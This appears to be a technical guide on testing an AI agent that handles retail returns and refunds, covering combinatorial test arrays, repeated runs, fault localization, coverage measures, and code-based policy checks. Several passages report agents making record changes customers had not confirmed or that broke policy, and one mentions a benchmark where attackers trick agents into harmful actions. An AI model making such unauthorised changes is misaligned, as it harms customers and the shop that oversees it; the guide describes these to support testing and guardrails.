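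*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) studies arrays that include every combination at least λ times. Such an array needs at least λ · v^t rows. Repeating the basic array λ times always works, but far fewer rows can be enough. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, 2020) uses the example of the Unix "sort" command, which has 18 on-off options. Eight tests cover every pair of settings at least once, so repeating them five times would take 40 tests. A array designed for the purpose covers every pair at least five times in 27 tests.

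For the return table, nine tries of every pair need at least 9 × 9 = 81 runs. One way to reach this minimum is to run the earlier 27-row array three times, since it includes every pair three times. Another is to use 81 different requests. Let a, b, c and d each run from 0 to 2, and fill the ten columns with

(a, b, a+2b+c, a+2b+2c, a+2b+d, a+2b+2d, a+b+c+d, a+b+c+2d, a+b+2c+d, a+b+2c+2d)

modulo 3. Every pair then appears nine times and every triple three times, before any changes for constraints.

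| Plan | Runs | Cost | Time to decide refunds | Tries of each pair | Tries of each triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 rows, nine times | 126 | $76 | 1.2 hours | at least 9 | none for at least 48% of triples |
| 27 rows, three times | 81 | $49 | 2.3 hours | 9 | none for 12% of triples, at least 3 for the rest |
| 81 rows, once | 81 | $49 | 6.8 hours | 9 | 3 |
| 45 rows, nine times | 405 | $243 | 3.8 hours | at least 27 | at least 9 |

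New rows find more failures than repeats do for the same number of runs, but each one needs its own expected outcome. If a reliable program can calculate the refunds, the 81 different requests are the best choice. If a person has to decide each refund, running 27 rows three times each is a sensible compromise. New rows also help when another condition hides a failure. An agent that correctly refuses a final-sale item never calculates a refund, so repeating that row won't expose a mistake about exchange rates. Once a row has failed, though, the tester needs to repeat it to learn how often it fails.

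### Showing that an agent has not got worse

Showing that an agent is reliable takes more runs than catching it failing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for a repeated test: pass, fail and inconclusive. The method calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it.

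Suppose a shop requires a success rate of 85%. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs has an interval of about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 out of 100, but becomes a pass at 180 out of 200. At 200 runs per row, the 14-row array would cost $1,680 each time the shop ran it.

A sequential test can stop sooner. Suppose a pass rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each success, and doubles it after each failure, because a failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%. The tester accepts the agent when the score falls below 0.105 and rejects it when the score rises above 18. These limits keep the chance of rejecting an agent with a 90% pass rate to about 5%, and the chance of accepting one with an 80% pass rate to about 10%. The test ends after five runs if all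 of them fail, or after 20 if all of them succeed.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for a fixed-length test. However, every run in the comparison succeeded, so 22 is the number of successes in a row that satisfied the test, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects an agent that has got worse. The whole evaluation used five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, and its 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

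The same problem affects AgentAssay's most striking figure. Besides counting successes, AgentAssay compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it called, how many steps it took and what the run cost. Comparing fingerprints detected changes with a power of 86%, while counting successes had a power of zero because no run had failed, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some of the runs, but it is not evidence that the agent issued a wrong refund. Bhardwaj is preparing experiments with deliberately introduced faults, which would be a fairer test.

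Testing many rows also produces false alarms. If each row has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 51% with 14 rows and 90% with 45. Bhardwaj corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are more tests.

A shop could instead compare the overall pass rates of two versions, but small differences take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 coding tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about nine runs per task and detecting a 1-point improvement took about 36.

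### From a failed row to a list of suspects

A failed return request contains ten single values, 45 pairs and 120 triples, and any of them could be responsible. With 20 factors, there are 4,845 four-way combinations in every row. Kuhn and colleagues narrow the list like this:

1. List every combination in the failed rows.
2. Remove those that also occur in a row that passed. If a combination always causes a failure, no passing row can contain it.
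3. Run new tests on whatever remains.

Some patterns in the test results help narrow down the cause. For example, if every pairwise test passes, the cause must involve at least three factors. If the failed tests contain every possible pair of values for two factors, that pair of factors is not the cause.

The method can work very well on conventional software. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) lists the results of 19 tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 factors. The two tests that failed share five values, which form ten pairs and ten triples. All the pairs and nine of the triples also occur in tests that passed. The remaining triple, which involves two altitude separations and a setting that prevents the aircraft from climbing, is the documented fault.

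Kuhn and colleagues also show how the method can go slightly wrong. In their example, a program has a fault that needs c = 1 and d = 1, but it never reaches the faulty line if a and b are both 1. The pair therefore occurs in a passing test, and the method rules it out. Two triples remain, one combining the pair with a = 0 and the other combining it with b = 0. These are still useful because they describe when the failure happens.

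When source code is available, Kuhn and colleagues recommend an ordinary debugger instead of their method for finding the combination responsible. A debugger won't work on a language model, which makes their method attractive for agents. But they assume that the same input always gives the same output.

### How one lucky pass hides the cause

The earlier 27-row array includes each triple from the first four factors of the return table once. Suppose an agent mishandles returns that combine a split shipment with a foreign currency, whatever the promotion and payment. Three rows contain this pair: 1 1 0 2, 1 1 1 0 and 1 1 2 1.

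The method works if all three rows fail and the rest pass. The failed rows contain 16 different pairs, and 15 of them also occur in rows that passed, so the remaining pair is the cause.

Now suppose the agent fails on this pair only 30% of the time, and the tester sees a failure only in row 1 1 1 0. The other two rows passed by luck, so the method removes the true cause. It leaves the four triples in the failed row, and the tester may spend an afternoon investigating an unrelated expired promotion. A single lucky pass would also have removed the true cause. With one run per row, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the three rows fails, but only a 2.7% chance that all three do. When the tester sees a failure from this pair, the method therefore keeps the true cause only about 4% of the time.

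The remedy is to estimate how often each combination fails instead of removing it after one pass. Suppose the tester runs each of the 27 rows ten times, at a cost of $162, and the agent fails on 2% of other requests for unrelated reasons. The expected results are:

| Suspect | Runs | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split shipment and foreign currency | 30 | 9.0 | 30% |
| Split shipment | 90 | 10.2 | 11% |
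| Foreign currency | 90 | 10.2 | 11% |
| Split shipment and expired promotion | 30 | 3.4 | 11% |
| Split shipment and home currency | 30 | 0.6 | 2% |

The true cause has the highest failure rate of any pair. The rate stays at 30% whether an expired or an active promotion is added, so the promotion makes no difference. In real tests, a combination expected to produce nine failures could easily produce five or thirteen, so the tester should rerun the few combinations with the highest failure rates before settling on one.

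Existing tools also rank suspected causes. Ji and colleagues describe an earlier tool, BEN, which scores each value partly by what share of the tests containing it failed. Their own method calculates the probability that each combination is a cause. It starts by assuming that small combinations are more likely to be causes than large ones, and testers can add what they know about the system. But the method treats each combination as either a cause or not, so a shop would need to adapt it for an agent that fails only some of the time.

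### Setting one condition back at a time

The tester can also start from one failed request and simplify it. Suppose the agent fails on 2 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 2, a partly delivered order in a foreign currency with an expired promotion, a bundle and a goodwill credit. The tester resets each of these five conditions to its ordinary value in turn, works out the right refund for each new request, and runs each request several times.

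The table shows the results in two invented cases. In the first, the only problem is the fault described earlier in the shop's refund function, which occurs every time a partly delivered order, a foreign currency and a goodwill credit are combined, and only then. In the second, the model also makes a mistake in 30% of requests that combine a foreign currency with an expired promotion.

| Condition set back | Failure rate, one cause | Failure rate, two causes |
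|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Partly delivered → single shipment | 0% | 30% |
| Foreign → home currency | 0% | 0% |
| Expired → no promotion | 100% | 100% |
| Bundle → ordinary item | 100% | 100% |
| Goodwill credit → none | 0% | 30% |

With one cause, the failure disappears exactly when the tester removes a condition it needs. When there are two causes, only changing the currency stops the failure completely, so a tester could mistake the foreign currency for the whole cause. Testing a request with a foreign currency and nothing else unusual reveals the mistake, because that request passes. The drop in the failure rate from 100% to 30% is another clue, but a tester who records only whether a request ever failed would miss it.

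To separate the causes, the tester keeps each change that leaves some failures and undoes each one that stops them:

1. Change to a single shipment. The agent still fails sometimes, so keep the change.
2. Change to the home currency. The failures stop, so restore the foreign currency.
3. Remove the promotion. The failures stop, so restore it.
4. Change to an ordinary item, then remove the goodwill credit. The agent still fails sometimes after each change, so keep both.

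A foreign currency and an expired promotion remain. The tester then goes back to the original request, removes the promotion and repeats the process, which leads to the fault in the refund function.

If the failure rate might be as low as 30%, the tester needs to run each simplified request up to nine times, stopping at the first failure. Five such requests cost at most $27. The tester can still mistake an irrelevant condition for a necessary one if every run without it happens to pass, or dismiss a necessary condition if a run without it fails for an unrelated reason.

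Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), removes larger pieces first. It divides the input into parts, tests whether a smaller version still causes the failure, and divides the input more finely if none does. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. In one case, it reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three. Five conditions are too few for this method to save much testing, but it could help shorten a long conversation in which only a few messages matter.

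### Arrays that identify the fault

Locating arrays, which Colbourn and McClary introduced in *Locating and detecting arrays for interaction faults* (2008), identify the cause without follow-up tests. Each possible set of faulty combinations, up to a chosen number, produces a different pattern of failed rows. The nine-row pairwise array can't do this because each row contains six pairs that appear in no other row, so if only that row fails, any of the six could be the cause. The 27-row array for four factors can locate a single faulty pair, because each pair occurs in three rows and no two pairs occur in the same three.

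Detecting arrays make it easier to identify faulty combinations from the pattern of failed tests. If there are no more faulty combinations than the array is designed for, a combination is faulty exactly when every test containing it fails. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) extends detecting arrays to systems in which some combinations can't occur.

*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) argues that follow-up tests don't suit systems whose results vary, because the choice of each new test depends on earlier results. But a lucky pass also changes the pattern of results in a locating array, so the paper allows for redundancy by including combinations more often than the basic guarantee requires. For a shop, repeated follow-up tests would probably take less work, since they require extra refund decisions only after something has failed.

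### What to keep after a failure

Before keeping a failed request as a permanent test, the shop should check that its policy determines the correct answer. Cao attributes a failure to the policy if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case, and a competent person could reasonably have made the same decision.

If the policy is clear, the shop should keep the smallest failing combination, the records and customer instructions that produce it, and the expected outcome. Suppose the customer with the goodwill credit returns a €50 item, and the shop deducts the $11.50 credit, worth €10. The test should list €40 as the expected refund and note that the faulty function gave €38.50. A written expected outcome also helps when a language model judges the replies. In the COPAL tests, Liu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people 80.5% of the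 time when it had one, compared with 56.5% when it had only the full policy.

The failure rate belongs in the record too, because it determines how many passes are needed to show that a repair worked. The refund function failed every time, so one correct result is good evidence, and the shop can test the function directly without paying for a model. The mistake with expired promotions happened 30% of the time, so even if the repair had no effect, nine passes in a row would occur by luck 4% of the time. The simplified requests that passed are also worth keeping, to check that the repair hasn't broken them.

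The shop should rerun these tests whenever it changes the model, the policy or a tool. It should also run them on a schedule, because an agent's failures can change while the model's name stays the same. Still, about 90% of the failures in *M³-Test* occurred again on a second run.

Some repairs may become unnecessary over time. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes checking this for coding agents by replaying an old failure in two copies of a project, identical except that only one includes the repair. If the agent now succeeds in both, the repair may no longer be needed. The paper's comparisons with other models used three runs in each condition, which is too few to reliably detect an occasional failure. An agent that still fails 30% of the time would pass all three runs about a third of the time, and the shop might then delete a rule it still needs.

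## Measuring what was tested and handling what was not

After a few months of testing, a shop usually has a mixture of rows from a covering array, old failures, and cases that staff wrote by hand. It can measure the combinatorial coverage of these tests, which is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in at least one test. A covering array of strength t has 100% coverage. Other test sets have less, often much less than their size suggests.

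### Coverage of a small set of tests

An example from Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, has four tests of four yes-or-no factors. With labels from the return table, it looks like this:

| Test | Split shipment | Foreign currency | Expired promotion | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
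| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

There are six pairs of factors, and each pair can combine in four ways, so there are 24 pairs of values. The tests contain 19 of them, or 79%. Two of the missing pairs are a split shipment with a foreign currency and a split shipment with an expired promotion, which are both part of the coat and boots problem. The tests contain 15 of the 32 triples, or 47%.

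The paper also defines a stricter measure, which counts two factors as covered only if the tests include every combination of their values. The same four tests score 33% on this measure, because they fully cover only two of the six pairs of factors. A coverage figure therefore means little without its definition.

Many people write tests by starting with an ordinary case and changing one condition at a time. For n factors with v values each, this takes 1 + n(v − 1) tests, which cover (1 + t(v − 1)) / v^t of the combinations of t values. The return table would need 21 such tests, covering 225 of the 405 pairs (56%) and 840 of the 3,240 triples (26%). The 180 missing pairs are exactly those that combine two unusual values, so these tests would miss every failure that needs two unusual conditions. An array of 14 tests covers all 405 pairs.

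Tests with low coverage can still find many faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which changing one condition at a time found as many faults as two pairwise methods that used more tests. This can easily happen when most faults need only one condition to trigger them.

### What existing test sets covered

NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists measurements of test sets that engineers wrote by conventional methods. The table below gives the percentage of combinations each test set contained, with blanks where NIST gives no figure.

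| What the tests were for | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way | 6-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 | |
| Spacecraft component | 96 | 92 | 82 | 66 | 47 |
| Spacecraft control | 94 | 83 | 67 | 54 | |
| Train control | 83 | 55 | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Four Java libraries | 50–69 | 25–44 | | | |
| Data analytics, six sets | 12–65 | 1–39 | | | |

The spacecraft control software had 82 factors and 7,489 tests, according to Kuhn. By the stricter measure, the tests fully covered 82% of the pairs of factors. Although carefully written, they covered only 94% of the 14,761 pairs of values and missed nearly 900, some of which may have been impossible. A set of tests designed to include every pair would need at least 36 tests, because two of the factors have six values each, and probably not many more.

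*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, NIST's free tool for these calculations, reads a file with one test per row and one factor per column. It can also add tests until the coverage reaches a chosen level. A shop would first have to record the values of the ten factors for each of its hand-written tests, which may take longer than running the tool.

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the untested share of combinations to estimate how much risk remains. For an agent this is a crude estimate, because combinations differ widely in how often they occur and how much harm a mistake does. An untested 5% of combinations could appear in most requests or in almost none.

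### Comparing the tests with real requests

The shop can find out which by comparing its tests with its records. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe how to list the combinations that occur in one set of data but not in another. A small example compares two tests with four observations of the same six factors. The observations contain 29 pairs of values, and the tests cover 20 of them (69%), leaving a difference of nine pairs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) expresses the difference as a fraction, which is 9/29, or 31%, in this example. The fraction is 0 when the tests contain every observed combination and 1 when they contain none of them.

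Suppose the shop compares the four tests above with a month of returns. In one of those returns, a customer sent back an ordinary item from a split shipment, paid for in a foreign currency with an expired promotion. That return adds three pairs to the difference: the two already mentioned, and a split shipment without a bundle.

With ten factors the list can get long and repetitive, because a request that contains one untested pair also contains eight untested triples, one for each of the other factors. Kuhn and colleagues therefore filter out any combination that contains a smaller one already on the list.

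The shop can then rank the remaining combinations by multiplying how often each one occurs by the cost of a mistake. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended coverage measures to include this frequency. The figures below are invented.

| Untested combination | Requests a month | Cost of one mistake | Cost if every one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer, final sale, past the window | 12 | $250 | $3,000 |
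| Split shipment, expired promotion, exchange | 300 | $4 | $1,200 |
| Foreign currency, gift card, earlier partial refund | 40 | $20 | $800 |

The rarest combination comes first. The last column is an upper limit, since the agent may handle all of these requests correctly, but ranking by it gives a reasonable order for writing tests. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) estimates the cost of an automated tax system's errors from the penalties that real taxpayers face. A shop could estimate the cost of its agent's errors from its own reversed refunds and complaints.

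The records can also supply the tests. The 2021 NIST paper mentions projects that recorded live transactions, replayed them after each software change, and used coverage measurements to find what the recordings lacked. But records contain only what has already happened, so if the shop starts selling in another country, it should compare its tests with the first orders from there as soon as they arrive.

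### What 100% coverage can hide

A shop could test every pair and triple in the return table and still refund a husband for his wife's boots, because the table has no factor for who is asking. Coverage is the share of combinations in the table that have been tested, so adding a forgotten factor can lower it even though the tests are the same.

The coverage figure also counts tests whose expected outcome is wrong. If the tester wrongly decided that a customer is owed €45, an agent that refunds €45 passes and the combination counts as covered. A combination also counts as covered if the agent fails on it 30% of the time but happened to succeed once. For an agent, the shop should report the number of runs along with the coverage and exclude runs in which the simulated customer left out a condition. Rows that end in a correct refusal also count as covered, even though they don't test a refund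 calculation.

Other kinds of coverage have similar gaps. Bhardwaj measures the share of an agent's tools that the tests use, and notes that one trivial call to a tool counts the same as many varied calls.

Coverage of requests also doesn't show how much of the surrounding code ran. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers' own tests for ten popular agent systems executed an average of 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in code that depends on the model's output. Line coverage ranged from 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught about a third of them. The researchers then wrote a program to generate better tests, which found 122 bugs in current versions of the systems. Developers had confirmed 69 of these by the time the paper appeared. A shop can fairly easily measure coverage of both requests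 and code in the same test runs.

### Sending untested combinations to a person

A program can also use the list of tested combinations while the agent is working. Before the agent changes anything, the program codes the request by the ten factors and looks up each combination in the list. If any combination was never tested, a person takes over or approves the agent's proposal.

Every request contains many combinations, so even a small share of untested ones can cause the check to flag most requests. A ten-factor request has 120 triples. If 95% of all triples were tested, the chance that all 120 had been tested would be 0.95^120, or 0.2%, assuming each triple in a request is equally likely to be any of them, independently of the rest. The check would therefore flag 99.8% of requests. It would still flag 70% with 99% of triples tested, and 11% with 99.9% tested.

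The check would flag fewer requests in real traffic because most requests consist largely of ordinary values, which almost any set of tests includes. Suppose again that each factor independently takes an unusual value in 10% of requests, and that it has two equally common unusual values. Suppose also that the untested 5%, or 162 triples, are a random selection from the 960 that combine three unusual values. Then only the 7% of requests with at least three unusual values can contain an untested triple. Most of those have exactly three, which form a single triple with a 1 in 6 chance of being untested. In all, the check would flag about 1.7% of requests.

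That is still 1,700 requests a month for a shop that receives 100,000, or about 140 hours of work at five minutes each. Testing the 162 missing triples would take at most 162 tests, which would cost $97 to run once and take 13.5 hours to decide. With a table this small, the shop should write the missing tests and keep the live check for what the tests can't easily cover, such as a new payment method or two promotions on the same order. If the program can't code a request at all, that is a good reason to send it to a person.

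The shop can also limit the check to the factors where mistakes are expensive. Shipment, currency, promotion and payment form only four triples in each request, so with evenly drawn triples and 95% coverage, the check would flag 19% of requests instead of 99.8%. The 27-row array from earlier includes all 108 of these triples, so once the shop has run those tests, the check would flag none. It could then look for untested four-way combinations of the same factors. Each request contains only one. The shop can skip the check for questions that don't lead to a refund or another change.

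These figures are calculated from invented frequencies, and a busy sale could easily produce several times as many unusual requests. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) offers some related evidence from machine learning. It uses coverage differences to anticipate mistakes by classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. An untested combination is usually harmless, though. If the agent mishandles one in twenty, the reviewer will see 19 correct proposals for every wrong one and may start approving them without reading. Reviewing is more useful if the shop turns each decision into a new test, so that the same combination isn't flagged again.

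### Moving rules into code

When several rules interact, the shop can replace the agent's refund tool with a function that calculates the amount, instead of leaving that to the model. The agent can then issue refunds only through this function. For the boots, the agent would supply the order number, the item and the reason for the return. The function would look up the charges, exchange rates and promotion terms and apply the policy the same way every time.

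In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested a similar division of work. One language model translated each policy into formal rules in advance. Another extracted the facts from each question, and a solver, a conventional program, applied the rules to them. On 300 questions about airline fares and baggage fees, this method gave the right total 94% to 100% of the time with the three larger models. The same models scored at most 38% when they received the whole policy in the prompt and answered directly. Rewording the questions hardly affected the solver's results, which stayed between 93% and 98%.

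The comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. The models that answered directly wrote only about 60 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, which left little room to work through a fee calculation. They were also weaker than current models. On income tax, all four models got exactly 31% right with the method, which suggests that the main problem was in the translated rules and not in the facts each model extracted. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps. Simpson and colleagues' rule engine has the same limitation, since it applies a wrongly written rule just as consistently as a correct one.

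Wrong facts do as much damage as wrong rules. In the airline examples, one misread route or wrong digit was enough to cause a wrong result. A function should therefore read as much as possible from the shop's records, and the agent should supply only what the records can't contain, such as whether the customer says the boots are defective.

The solver also found two or three permissible answers in 94 of the 300 cases, because the airline's policy didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was the free one. This is the same kind of gap as the coat's exchange rate. The researchers told the solver to choose the cheapest answer.

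A more limited approach leaves the decision with the agent but has code check each tool call before it runs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the airline and retail policies of *τ²-Bench* into such checks. The checks cut the share of record-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Most blocked calls were changes the customer hadn't confirmed. If one "yes" counts as approval for several changes announced together, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% in the retail tasks.

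This approach depends on which rules the program translates. Of the 40 remaining violations in the retail tasks, 21 broke two rules it had never translated, one about where a refund goes and one about exchanging an item for itself. The checks also didn't improve the agent's success rate on retail tasks, which was 50.2% with them and 52.4% without, a difference that could be chance.

Code can introduce interaction failures of its own. In an early NOMOS translation, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, until the customer had been authenticated. Each part of the rule looked reasonable, but no conversation could proceed. An automatic review repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones, for this and other reasons.

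In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) went further and proved that their checking program follows its formal policy exactly. They wrote both in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden changes in the *τ²-Bench* tasks without the checks and none with them. The proof assumes that the formal policy and the facts are correct and that every important call goes through the check. In a later audit of conversations that a language model still judged to break the rules, Sankar and colleagues found some requirements missing from the formal policy and some incorrect records of customer consent.

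A check can block an agent's action, but the customer still needs an answer. When the agent was told only that a call had been blocked, it later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions. When it was also told which rule it had broken, the share rose to 9.1%. Many of the remaining actions should have stayed blocked, but the shop needs a way to pass the customer to a person.

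The combinations remain when rules are moved into code, but they are easier to test there because the software gives the same answer each time, a test takes almost no time or money to run, and a programmer can see which branches it reached.

### Narrowing what the agent does

The shop can also give the agent fewer combinations to handle. If staff take all exchanges and all returns from business customers, two factors drop from three values to two. The number of complete requests falls from 59,049 to 26,244, but the number of triples only from 3,240 to 2,616. Excluding a particular pair can create less work for staff. If 4% of returns involve a foreign currency and, independently, 10% involve an expired promotion, sending staff every return with both would give them 400 requests a month. The agent would then never face the coat and boots problem, or any larger combination containing this pair.

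How much less useful an agent becomes in a narrower role depends on what customers need. Sankar and colleagues tested agents that could read records but not change them on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to trick agents into harmful actions. Across seven areas of business, the restriction reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, success on them stayed at about 75%. These experiments concerned attacks, not unusual combinations, but the same tradeoff applies. An agent that could only look up returns would never issue a wrong refund, but it would be of little use to a customer who wants a refund.

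Simplifying the policy can remove a combination without turning anyone away. The coat affects the refund for the boots only because the shop takes back the discount if the remaining goods fall below $100. Target spreads the discount over all the items and has no such threshold. Under that rule, the refund for the boots is €54 regardless of the coat's price or the exchange rate. The shop would lose some money to customers who add an item to reach the threshold and then return it. It can estimate that loss from past orders and compare it with the cost of testing and correcting a more complicated rule. The argument for simplifying is strong when the more complicated rule protects only a few euros, but it rests on reasoning about the policy rather than an experiment with agents.

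### Limiting the harm of a mistake

Some mistakes will get through, so it matters how much damage each can do. The case for the following measures is also based on how they work.

A spending cap is simple to enforce in code. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, so a program refuses a payment of 70 and calculates that 40 would be allowed. Reducing the payment works when the amount of a purchase is flexible, but a customer who is owed a €70 refund should get all of it, so a shop should send the request to a person. Caps also prevent only some mistakes. A rule that no refund can exceed what the customer paid for the item would stop the agent from refunding €60 for boots that cost €54, but not from refunding €45 when the shop owes €54. A daily limit on total refunds would keep the losses from a common error from growing very large, but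 it would do little about a rare one.

Making actions reversible gives the shop time to notice mistakes. For example, it could hold each refund for a day before paying it and have a separate program recalculate the amount. The shop can easily top up a refund that was too small, but to recover one that was too large it has to ask the customer for money. An agent may also repeat an action when it receives no reply and assumes the first attempt failed. LEANGUARD prevents this by recording a call before it runs and blocking a second attempt while the outcome of the first is unknown.

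With gradual release, the agent starts with a small share of requests. This limits the number of customers a common mistake affects, but a small share, like a short pilot, is likely to miss any particular rare combination. The shop could instead start the agent on requests with at most two unusual values, which are 93% of the total under the earlier assumptions, and add other combinations as tests cover them.
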